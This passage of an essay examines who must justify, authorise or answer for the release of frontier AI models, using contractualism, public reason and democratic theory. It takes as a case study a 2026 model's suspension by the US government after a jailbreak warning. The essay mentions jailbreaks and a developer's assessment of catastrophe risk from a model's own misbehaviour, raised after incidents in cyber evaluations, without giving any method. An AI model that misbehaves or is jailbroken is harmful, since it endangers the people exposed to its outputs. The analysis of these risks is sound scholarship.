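| Everyone runs the same independent risk | 100 | 1 in a million | Almost certain |
| All the risk falls on one million patients of hospitals with old computers | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Almost certain |
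| A single disaster kills either everyone or no one | 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

A developer that reported only the average would understate the hospital patients' complaint by a factor of 100. If it can identify these patients, it should warn their hospitals or help fix the hospitals' computers before releasing the system.

The single disaster is harder for contractualists. If we consider the complaints people have before the event, each person's complaint is the same as when the deaths are scattered. If we consider the complaints people would have afterwards, and weigh them by the chance that anyone will have them, the disaster counts for far less than 100 scattered deaths. If we don't weigh them by that chance, we have to forbid anything that could conceivably kill someone. And because contractualists don't add complaints together, it makes no difference on any of these readings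 whether the disaster would kill 100 million people or eight billion.

Contractualists can reply that Scanlon describes only what we owe to each other, and that humanity's survival may matter for other reasons. This reply is fair, but it means contractualism works better for identifying whom a release treats badly than for deciding how much extinction risk to accept.

### Reasons that people with different values can accept

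Rawls started from the fact that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the best way to live. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he concluded that political power is legitimate only when exercised under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. On fundamental questions, officials and citizens should therefore give reasons that people with other beliefs could also accept, which he called public reasons.

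If a developer said it was releasing a model because humanity's destiny is to create superior minds, only people who already believed in that destiny would have a reason to accept the decision. If it said the model would help hospitals protect patients' records, nearly everyone would recognize that as a good purpose, even if they doubted the model would help or thought the risk too high.

Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that nobody has natural authority over anyone else, so a rule binds people only if each of them has enough reason to accept it. Their reasons can differ. A Catholic might accept a ban on sexual chatbots for religious reasons, and a feminist might accept it because she objects to how companies train them. But if someone has good reason, by her own standards, to prefer no rule at all, Gaus thinks the rule has no authority over her.

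On either theory, it is unclear whether a company that releases a model exercises the kind of power that must be justified in this way. Rawls was writing about the state, which can fine and imprison people. He left churches, universities and other private associations free to reason from their own values. OpenAI cannot imprison anyone, and a customer who dislikes its rules can use Claude instead.

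The legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that social media companies govern by deciding whose speech people see, and that AI developers govern by setting rules that affect what people across the world can ask and find out. He draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks that people who exercise power through algorithms owe those subject to it enough explanation for a reasonable person to work out whether that power is legitimate.

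Abiri uses "legitimacy" differently from Rawls. He asks whether people *believe* that someone holds power rightfully, and he points out that social media companies lost people's trust even though they gave them many new ways to speak. But people can be wrong about who holds power rightfully, and might trust a company that has no right to its power. His evidence is therefore stronger support for thinking that a developer would be wise to explain itself than for thinking that it has a duty to.

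A developer makes rules only for its users, who can usually leave, but people who don't use the model can't escape the risk. Neither group's relationship to the developer is quite like that of citizens to a state, though the users' relationship gets closer to it as a model becomes harder to do without. Scanlon's theory fits a release better because it covers anything one party does to another, whether or not the company governs.

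Gaus's theory could even favour the developer. If people are free to act until someone justifies a rule against it, the company can release its system unless the government justifies blocking it. A critic would start instead from people's freedom from dangers that others create, which would require the company to justify the release first. The theory doesn't settle which starting point is right, and much of the disagreement about AI releases is about that question.

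### What a public justification would contain

Scanlon's comparison of complaints and Rawls's demand for shared reasons suggest that a developer should publish five things.

- **The benefits it claims.** These are what people would lose if it held the model back, so it should compare the new model with those they already have.
- **The risks it accepts.** It should describe the danger that remains after safeguards, and how uncertain the estimate is.
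- **Who bears them.** An average doesn't reveal the strongest complaint, so the developer should pick out groups that face more danger or gain less.
- **The alternatives it rejected.** A person can reasonably object to a risk that a cheap precaution or a short delay would have removed.
- **The premises in dispute.** The developer should identify the assumptions that informed people reject, and explain why it relies on them anyway.

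The closest thing to such a justification that developers now publish is the system card. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a card that also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that went only to a few trusted partners.

The card covers risk better than benefits. Anthropic introduces it as a set of evaluations carried out before release, including the tests its safety policy requires. But test scores measure what a model can do, not what people gain from it. In its launch announcement, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 led on nearly all the benchmarks it had tried, with the largest lead on long and complex tasks. That would matter a lot to a programmer, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept some risk.

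Evaluations also give little information about who bears the risk, because they measure the model and not the people around it. A hospital cannot learn from a model's hacking score whether its own patients are in more danger than other people. Anthropic was more open about the burden on its users, admitting at the launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would block some harmless requests.

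As for alternatives, Anthropic explains in the card that it released the model in two forms because its capabilities were so powerful. That is a good reason for not giving everyone Mythos 5, but not for giving everyone Fable 5 in June instead of September. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. Anthropic said it had since improved them until they were "robust enough for a general release". This is a relevant public reason, but an outsider would need to know what level of robustness Anthropic considered enough.

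The risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour shows why disputed premises matter. The card's summary originally called this risk "low", while a later section called it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, more than two weeks after the launch. In September, in the card for the models' successors, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" because incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain. The company deserves credit for publishing both changes. But the second change shows that the June assessment depended on how far the company could trust its understanding of its models' behaviour, and a full justification would have highlighted that assumption at the time.

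A system card isn't meant to do all this, and Anthropic is supposed to explain in its periodic risk reports why the benefits justify the risks. But someone who wants to know why she should accept a particular release has to piece the answer together from the system card, the announcement and a risk report written on a different schedule.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Fable 5 was available for only three days before export controls on foreign users led Anthropic to shut it off for everyone. The episode is a good test of the view that a decision must be justified to everyone it affects, because Anthropic and the government both made decisions that affected millions of people.

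The warning about a jailbreak came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies raised concerns. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The formal order arrived in the early evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

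Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that he cited laws about such uses but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. So the letter gave a reason, but apparently a very general one that did not explain why these models posed the risk or why a narrower order would not be enough.

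That matters because the order went far beyond China and Russia. It required a licence for access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A nurse in Lyon who used Fable 5 to translate medical articles could reasonably ask why concerns about Russian military intelligence should restrict her access. The government might have had an answer, for example that hostile states can get access through friendly countries, but she could not judge it because nobody had given it to her.

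Officials did offer more reasons, but mostly anonymously to reporters. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, gives their account of an earlier dispute over Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, then learned that about 50 others already had it. They said that Anthropic took days to name the others, and that one was a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name, and said it had quickly cut off the South Korean company's access.

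If the officials' account is accurate, they had a serious reason to worry about who was getting the most powerful version of the model. That was a reason to control access to Mythos, but it hardly explains why a safeguarded public model had to be taken down within hours. One official told the Post that Anthropic had failed to comply with a voluntary testing scheme set up by the president's order of 2 June. That order gave officials 60 days to work out a central part of the process, and only ten had passed. Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

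An emergency can excuse officials for acting before they have written out their reasons, but not for failing to give them later. Supporters of the government can say that it had little time to act. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Even so, officials had 19 days between the order and the model's return in which to give their reasons.

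Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that other publicly available models could do the same things, and that withdrawing models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases. People outside the company can check and argue about these reasons, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in restoring the model, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the threat of another shutdown could have hurt the sale. That interest is a good reason to want someone else to check Anthropic's argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

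Anthropic also told the public that it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own decision did not quite meet that standard. Nobody outside the company could see what level of remaining risk would have led it to withhold Fable 5, and the customers and strangers exposed to that risk had no process for objecting. Anthropic can fairly answer that it published far more than the government did, and that it cannot threaten anyone with criminal penalties, as Lutnick did in his letter. The government gave a less complete explanation than Anthropic, even though it owed a fuller one because it used the coercive power that Rawls had in mind.

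The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. EdexLive's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's explanation that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", to ensure "alignment" across the government and strengthen American leadership in AI. This explanation shows that officials were satisfied, but doesn't reveal what satisfied them.

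Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a filter the company had added for the behaviour that worried officials, and acknowledges that the filter would more often block harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and called for regulation that applied equally to all leading developers.

A public justification has to show, among other things, that similar cases are treated equally, because a principle must cover all of them. An official had told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the time the controls ended, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials may have been applying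 the same standard to a model that had caught up, but they hadn't published the standard, so neither company could show whether they were.

### When reasons have to stay secret

If every decision needed a full public explanation, some good decisions would become impossible. A government that explained exactly how a jailbreak worked would help attackers use it, and an intelligence agency that revealed how it knew about a Chinese plan might lose its source. Developers also have secrets, such as the details of their filters.

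The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that officials may keep secrets if they can publicly defend keeping them. A city doesn't have to announce where its police will set up speed checks next week, but it can announce that it uses them and let people debate the policy. Similarly, the public can learn what kind of danger justifies suspending an AI model, how serious it must be and who checked the evidence, while only the developer and a trusted reviewer see the technical details.

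Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks shows that officials could publish how serious a jailbreak is without publishing the jailbreak itself. The scale would score each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Outsiders would still have to trust whoever did the scoring, so secrecy makes independent review more important. A government that withholds details from the public should still give some to the affected company, at least in confidence.

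### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls asked only for reasons that *reasonable* citizens could accept, meaning those who are willing to cooperate on fair terms and who recognise that others can disagree with them in good faith. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objected that this restriction disguises a political choice about whom to exclude as a moral requirement. A developer could do the same by dismissing people who fear extinction as hysterics, or people who think building artificial minds is a sin as fanatics, and then claiming that every reasonable person accepts the release of its system.

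Rawls's defenders can answer that he excluded people for refusing to live with others on fair terms, not for holding unusual beliefs. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody can be reasonable in his sense. So can a devout person who would never use a chatbot, as long as she doesn't try to impose her faith on her neighbours. Even unreasonable people keep their rights, and a developer has no more right to endanger them than to endanger anyone else.

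The definition is defensible, but a company with a product to sell shouldn't judge who meets it. It would do better to respond to the content of each objection, whoever makes it. Gaus avoids part of the problem by letting people object on religious and other personal grounds, but this also lets more people defeat any proposed rule. If developers are free to release until a rule stops them, the devout person's objections could defeat a safety law as easily as an industry lobbyist's could, so letting more people object doesn't necessarily protect them better.

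### When good reasons support several decisions

People who give only public reasons can still reach opposite conclusions. In June 2026, one person might have wanted Fable 5 released with its filters, because millions would benefit and the remaining danger seemed small. Another might have wanted only vetted organisations to use it for six more months, because a mistake could shut down hospitals. Both care about useful tools and safety, and differ only in how much weight they give each. A critic may conclude that public justification is empty, since a clever company can find an acceptable reason for whatever it wants to do.

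Requiring that a decision be justified to everyone it affects rules some decisions out. A developer cannot justify an early release to strangers by the date of its share sale, and officials cannot justify a shutdown by their dislike of a company's politics. A developer that has to name the alternatives it rejected will also find it harder to ignore one that is cheap and much safer. Gaus expected several rules to pass such a test, and thought a society could settle on any of them as long as everyone had reason to prefer it to no rule. Rawls likewise expected citizens to go on disagreeing after exchanging public reasons, and then to vote.

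A developer's customers and the strangers it puts at risk have no vote on whether it releases a system. When either a general release or six more months of restricted access could be justified, the company picks one. Even a good explanation of that choice doesn't show why the company had the right to make it.

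## The view that the public must authorise the release

When Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who had elected him, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). The interview aired on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025. At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei said he was uncomfortable with a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always called for regulation.

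His answer doesn't show that anything is wrong. Nobody elected the head of Toyota either, and he decides which cars to sell even though they put people other than the buyers at risk. But some philosophers think a frontier model needs permission from the public, or from a body the public has empowered, before it is released, and that whoever gives permission must be able to refuse it. In *Lecture I* (2024), Seth Lazar asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves "democratically authorised" to pursue such a disruptive technology, and whether democratic societies want anyone to build it at all.

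People who vote against a release and lose have not agreed to it, so public authorisation is not collective consent. Defenders of this view have to explain why a vote would still give the developer a right it lacked before.

### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that experts are not entitled to decide for other people just because they know more, even if they are right. A doctor who knows that her neighbour should stop drinking, for example, has no right to lock up his whisky. His argument implies that Anthropic's staff would not be entitled to decide for other people even if they knew more than anyone else about whether their model is safe.

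Estlund thinks power over others needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Some eminent AI researchers expect the technology to kill everyone, while others think the idea absurd, so a public that wanted to defer to the experts would first have to choose between them.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that reasonable people disagree about values as well as facts. A developer may therefore be unable to justify a decision simply by showing that it is right, and they suggest that a fair political procedure might provide the missing justification. They are discussing who should choose an AI system's values, but the argument may also apply to release, since people disagree about how much risk to accept for a useful model.

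Some defenders of democracy use Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that a large public is more likely than a few experts to get the answer right. If each voter independently has a 51 percent chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority of 1,001 voters will choose it about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 percent. But if each voter's chance is only 49 percent, a majority of 1,001 will be right just 26 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, and voters who watch the same news don't. As Steingrüber and Baum note, the theorem applies to experts too. A majority of eleven independent experts who were each right 80 percent of the time would be right about 99 percent of the time. The case for requiring the public's permission therefore shouldn't depend on the public being better than experts at assessing jailbreaks.

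A developer might reply that Estlund was writing about the right to command and coerce, and that it gives no orders when it releases a model. This is a fair reply, but a developer can decide something for other people without giving them orders, as a man does for his neighbours when he stores explosives in his cellar. Estlund's argument works best against a company that defends a release by citing its expertise. The company's knowledge may support its estimate of the risk, but doesn't entitle it to decide for everyone else that the risk is acceptable. Showing that the company needs permission requires a further argument.

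Estlund also allows that someone can have authority without anyone's agreement. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses because he dislikes her tone, but he must still do as she says because his refusal is wrong. A developer might claim similar authority if its model were the only way to stop an attack already under way. It could hardly claim this for an ordinary product launch, or for an emergency it had helped to create.

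### Living at a company's discretion

Republican philosophers (unrelated to the American party) object to a developer's power even if the developer uses it well. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) starts from a slave whose master is kind. The master may never beat him, but could do so at any time, so the slave has to hope that his master stays in a good mood. Pettit calls having this kind of uncontrolled power over someone domination, even if one never uses it.

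A careful AI company can have this kind of power. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. It may have had good reasons both times, but people who relied on the threshold had no say in the changes.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young defined domination more broadly. She thought people were dominated if others could set the conditions of their actions and they had no such power in return, even if this happened only through the "structural consequences" of what the others did. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) applies her definition to search engines and social media feeds, which people can hardly avoid. The definition also fits some effects of releasing an AI model. If a new model makes hacking much easier, a small hospital has to spend money on defending its computers whether or not it buys the model.

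But drivers also have power over pedestrians, and nobody thinks that each car journey needs a vote. Pettit answers that the law controls what drivers do and citizens control the law. Similarly, a statute that set the terms of a release, and that courts enforced, might free people from a developer's discretion without anyone having to approve each model. The republican argument therefore supports binding rules more clearly than it supports separate permission for every release. Prior permission matters most for catastrophic risks, because courts can do little after a catastrophe.

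The argument also applies to governments. In June 2026, American officials effectively shut down Fable 5 with a letter, under no published standard. Giving such officials the power to approve every model would only transfer unchecked power from developers to the government, unless the law also controlled how officials used that power.

It is also not enough for a company to ask people what they think. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation. On the bottom rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, people give views that carry little weight. People share or control the decision only on the top rungs. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control would include the power to stop a system from being developed, which companies rarely offer the people they consult.

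### Standing as equals

Suppose five people share a house, and one of them always decides about repairs. She is considerate and has excellent taste, but the others may resent never getting a vote on the new kitchen, even if they love it. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny have developed this sort of complaint into a theory of relational equality, which holds that people should live together as equals rather than as superiors and inferiors. On this view, each person should have an equal say in decisions that shape their shared life.

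The complaint is that somebody else has more power, so the argument isn't defeated by the fact that an equal say is very small in a country with 150 million voters. A voter whose candidate loses by a million votes has had as much say in the election as her neighbour, but she had no say in Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5.

Wielinga and Buijsman support the argument with research on what makes a procedure seem fair. People care about "voice", meaning a chance to be heard, and about whether those in charge show they are willing to consider their needs. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, groups of people used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Letting them try out and discuss other divisions made the algorithm seem fairer, although 80 percent of the groups kept its answer. Explaining how it worked had no such effect.

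Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have discovered that there was no better division. Good public relations can also make people feel fairly treated when they aren't. Still, the study suggests that developers won't satisfy people just by publishing longer explanations.

Unequal power is common, however. Editors decide what goes in newspapers, and employers decide who gets promoted. Kolodny thinks such inequalities are less troubling when people can escape them, or when those with less power have equal control over some higher authority. The public doesn't need to vote on a chatbot's manners, because a customer who dislikes them can use another chatbot. But if a model makes attacks on her power grid more likely, she can't escape the risk by switching to another grid.

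Defenders of existing law can reply that citizens already have control through Congress, which could regulate releases at any time. This reply is strong when legislators have considered the risk and accepted it, but weaker when a bill dies because a committee never votes on it or its sponsors quarrel. A company that treats the lack of a law as permission should at least be able to say when legislators considered the risk.

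### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The best-known demand for public permission is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which concerns AI that nobody has yet built. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

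The ban would therefore remain until the public wanted superintelligence, even if all scientists agreed it was safe. People might reject a perfectly controllable machine because it would take their jobs or leave them with nothing important to do. The statement mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, along with extinction.

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or specify who would judge whether it existed. An opinion poll would measure support, but telling a pollster that you like an idea doesn't authorise anyone to act on it. A law passed by a bare majority would give permission but might not show strong support. A two-thirds vote in a referendum would do both, at least in the country that held it. The statement's own signatures can't establish whether there is public buy-in, because they record only the people who chose to sign.

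Critics can also ask why lifting the ban would need strong public support when the statement sets no such condition for imposing it. The obvious answer is that a government can repeal a ban but may not be able to undo superintelligence. That is a good reason for caution if the danger is as great as the signatories fear, but it won't persuade people who expect millions of people to die because of the delay.

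The ban would apply to development, so it would begin long before any release. If the danger is that a superintelligent system might escape from the laboratory, a vote on whether to sell it would come too late. A company that had already spent $100 billion on the system would also push hard for approval. But the ban covers only AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Someone could sign the statement and still think that OpenAI doesn't need anyone's permission to release its next coding model.

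### Who could give permission

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, distinguish two ways to authorise someone to decide for others. Citizens can do it directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or an authorised body can delegate the task, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. AI companies have neither kind of authorisation. Erman and Furendal would welcome companies being open and consulting widely, but that wouldn't make the companies anyone's representatives.

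Legislation is the most familiar way to authorise a release. Abiri would put important rules about AI in sources whose authority people already recognise, such as statutes, agency regulations, and industry codes that a regulator supervises. A legislature could decide how much catastrophic risk is tolerable and which tests a model must pass, and any developer that met the terms could release its model. Voters know whom to blame for a bad law, but legislators have to write it before they know what the next models can do, so they must use general words or keep amending it.

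The public can leave the details to a licensing body. In the United States, nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. An AI commission could judge each model on its own evidence. How well it represented the public would depend on its instructions. The commissioners would be applying a public decision if Congress told them to block models above a stated level of risk, but they would be making the decision themselves if Congress told them only to block "unacceptable" risks.

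Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas trust neither companies nor slow-moving regulators. In *We need to democratize AI*, they propose holding AI companies to account through citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate. They wrote after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. They think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. That may be so, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave for Microsoft, and a more legitimate board would have faced the same threat.

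An assembly's members represent everyone else only by resembling them, since nobody chose them. Suppose 55 percent of the population would favour a release. In a simple lottery for 100 places, there is about a 13 percent chance that supporters will get fewer than half of the seats. Organisers can reduce the error by balancing age, region and education, and members may change their minds as they learn more, which is the point of meeting. The assembly still has no power over a developer unless a legislature gives it some. (How well such assemblies have worked is a question about the evidence.)

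In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier proposes a more detailed plan. A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. AI companies and research groups could submit candidates, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The government would buy only models that followed one of the three. Developers could ignore the council if they were willing to give up federal contracts, which Frazier thinks few would do.

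The council would give ordinary people real influence over how models behave, but it wouldn't decide whether to release them. A model could follow an approved constitution and still be too dangerous to publish as downloadable weights. The companies would have a lot of influence over the choice, because they could write many of the candidates and industry experts would help prepare the training materials. Frazier could partly address this by letting the council reject every candidate. To turn his plan into a way of authorising releases, Congress would have to ask the council a different question, such as what level of risk justifies restricting a model, and make the answer binding.

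A referendum would let every voter decide. In 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They rejected the plan by 50.5 percent to 49.5, and the station never opened. The public can therefore refuse a technology even after it has been built, though at great expense. But the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and a country could hardly hold one for every model because many are out of date within 15 months. A referendum is better suited to a single large question, such as whether to lift a ban on superintelligence.

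| Form | Who decides | The question | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | What terms must every release meet? | Binds all developers under the country's law |
| Licensing body | Officials appointed under a statute | Does this model meet the terms? | Release is illegal without a licence |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Whatever the organisers ask | Usually advisory |
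| Frazier's council | 100 people chosen by lot | Which three constitutions should qualify a model for federal contracts? | Binds the government as a buyer; developers may opt out |
| Referendum | All voters | A single proposal, yes or no | Binding if the law makes it so |

Whichever form a country chooses, the public should be able to change its mind. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's power to revoke their consent to what a government is already doing, and that most work on "democratic" AI looks only at the stage before release. A licence could expire after a year or lapse if users reported a serious problem, but its ending could not withdraw model weights that had already been published.

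### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

When companies talk about "democratising" AI, they often mean letting more people use it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish this from sharing control over how AI is governed. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, recall that American parents in the 1950s could buy their children an atomic energy kit containing uranium. Owning the kit gave a family no say in nuclear policy. Publishing a model's weights also gives people access to AI without a say in how it is governed, and the company makes that irreversible decision on its own.

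The philosopher Annette Zimmermann (2026), in *Democratizing AI*, treats the deployment of AI as a political act that ought to be under democratic control. She would combine regulation with pressure from below, including stronger unions for technology workers and publicly owned open-source AI. In an essay, *How to really democratize AI*, she rejects the idea that companies share democratic values just because they operate in democracies.

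She also answers two common doubts. The first is that democracies decide badly. She replies that corporate boards are worse, and that the remedy is to repair democratic institutions, for instance by paying for investigative journalism. The second is that public control is impossible, and she replies that this becomes true only if everyone believes it. Her second answer is more convincing than her first. A democracy with better journalism might well make better decisions than a board, but developers are releasing models now, before any such repair. Her main example, German states buying police software from the American company Palantir, is also an easier case. A government can obviously let its citizens decide what it buys, but it is less obvious that they should decide what a private company sells.

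Johannes Himmelreich set out five objections to wider public participation in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the first being that AI doesn't need special democratic approval. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain his argument, participation takes considerable resources, so it needs a justification, such as the presence of coercion or a pervasive effect on people's lives. Himmelreich thinks AI adds neither, because a court that uses an algorithm was already coercive and the pervasive effects come from the institutions around the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because banks and hospitals depend on it. Wielinga and Buijsman add that a social network couldn't have its present influence without its algorithms. The first reply is rather broad, since people can't opt out of electricity or double-entry bookkeeping either. But Himmelreich's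 objection is weak when a release could help someone start a pandemic, because that risk would be pervasive even if no institution used the model.

He also thinks that new forms of participation would duplicate the governments we already have. Wielinga and Buijsman respond that in Dutch municipalities, civil servants have introduced algorithms without any policy decision by elected politicians. Himmelreich could reply that the politicians should supervise their staff. For frontier models, his objection is strong in a country whose legislature has set terms for releases, but weaker where the legislature hasn't, because there is little to duplicate.

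Participation also takes time and money, and the worst-off people have the least of both, so meetings meant to help them may be attended mostly by well-off retirees. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge this risk and suggest paying participants, though they add that some people, such as those too ill to work, will need others to speak for them. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody. These measures seem adequate for an assembly of 100 people, but not for a public consultation open to anyone who has the time.

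Himmelreich's fourth complaint is that participation is "morally myopic" and creates its own moral problems. Voters might, for example, ignore the interests of foreigners or future generations. Masley similarly warns that Christian nationalists could present imposing their religion as democracy. Young's remedy was to guarantee representation to oppressed groups. That helps groups that can send representatives, but future generations can't, so any system of public permission also needs constitutional rights that a majority can't vote away.

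Finally, Himmelreich doubts that participation is the right response to the injustices that make people call for it. If an algorithm denies loans to black applicants, they need fair loans more than a seat on a committee. Maas and Moreno Inglés partly agree, and want legal changes and different ownership of AI companies as well as participation. Wielinga and Buijsman would say that exclusion from the decision is itself one of the injustices. They are right, though fair loans would probably still be the applicants' first priority.

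Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight sceptical arguments are tempting but mistaken, though they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. Their position is closer to Himmelreich's than the papers' titles suggest. Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of government administration, so his objections count against large consultations and perhaps citizens' assemblies, but not against a law on releases or a licensing body that answers to an elected legislature.

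### One model and many publics

Even a perfect American law would give no say to most of the people a release affects, because they don't vote for Congress. A model that OpenAI puts on sale in San Francisco may be in use in Nairobi the same afternoon, and criminals can use it against a hospital in a country where few people have heard of it.

Political theorists disagree about who is entitled to a say in a decision. Some argue that everyone whose interests it affects is, which for a frontier model could mean the whole world. Others argue that only people who must obey the decision are. An American licensing law binds developers under American jurisdiction, so the second view might exclude Kenyans, although they would face the same risk of extinction as the Americans who voted for the law.

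Each country could decide for itself, as countries do with medicines. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month. National decisions like this protect a model's own users reasonably well, but the suspension did not protect Italians from what people elsewhere might do with ChatGPT. A national ban is even less effective when anyone can download the model's weights.

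A worldwide vote would include everybody, but a two-thirds majority could approve a model that everyone in the United States and the European Union opposed, since only about 10 percent of the world's people live there. If governments voted instead, Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would have as much weight as India. Rulers who have never faced a free election would also vote on behalf of their subjects, and their approval would hardly show that the public had given permission.

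Erman and Furendal see some hope in delegation. The Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross, an unelected body, a role in monitoring humanitarian law. Democratic states might one day delegate a similar task for AI, but probably to a charity or a scientific body, since a company selling models has too much to gain from the outcome. Such a body would first need a treaty, and the states with the strongest AI companies have the least reason to sign one.

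A more modest arrangement already exists for large construction projects. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station, must notify the countries at risk and let their public comment, but those countries get no veto. A similar rule for AI could require a government to consult other countries before licensing a model with dangerous capabilities, and to publish its answers to their objections. People in those countries would still not have authorised the release, but they would learn of the danger in time to prepare, and their governments could ask for changes while the developer could still make them.

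## The view that the developer must be answerable for the release

A licence or a vote can give a developer permission to release a model, but many of the promises it makes in return are about what it will do after the release, such as watching for misuse, keeping its safeguards working and withdrawing the model if something goes badly wrong. Someone has to check whether the developer keeps these promises, and be able to act if it doesn't. Some scholars and critics of the industry therefore think a company may release a model only if it will have to answer for the consequences.

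The best-known account of what it means to be answerable is Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can question the actor, which Bovens calls debating, and then pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation.

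By this definition, publishing a system card doesn't make a developer accountable, because nobody in particular has the job of reading it and demanding answers. Consulting the public doesn't either, since people who give their opinions beforehand may have no way to judge the result. Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. A company with frank and conscientious staff has the virtue, but it lacks the mechanism if nobody could call it to account once those people left.

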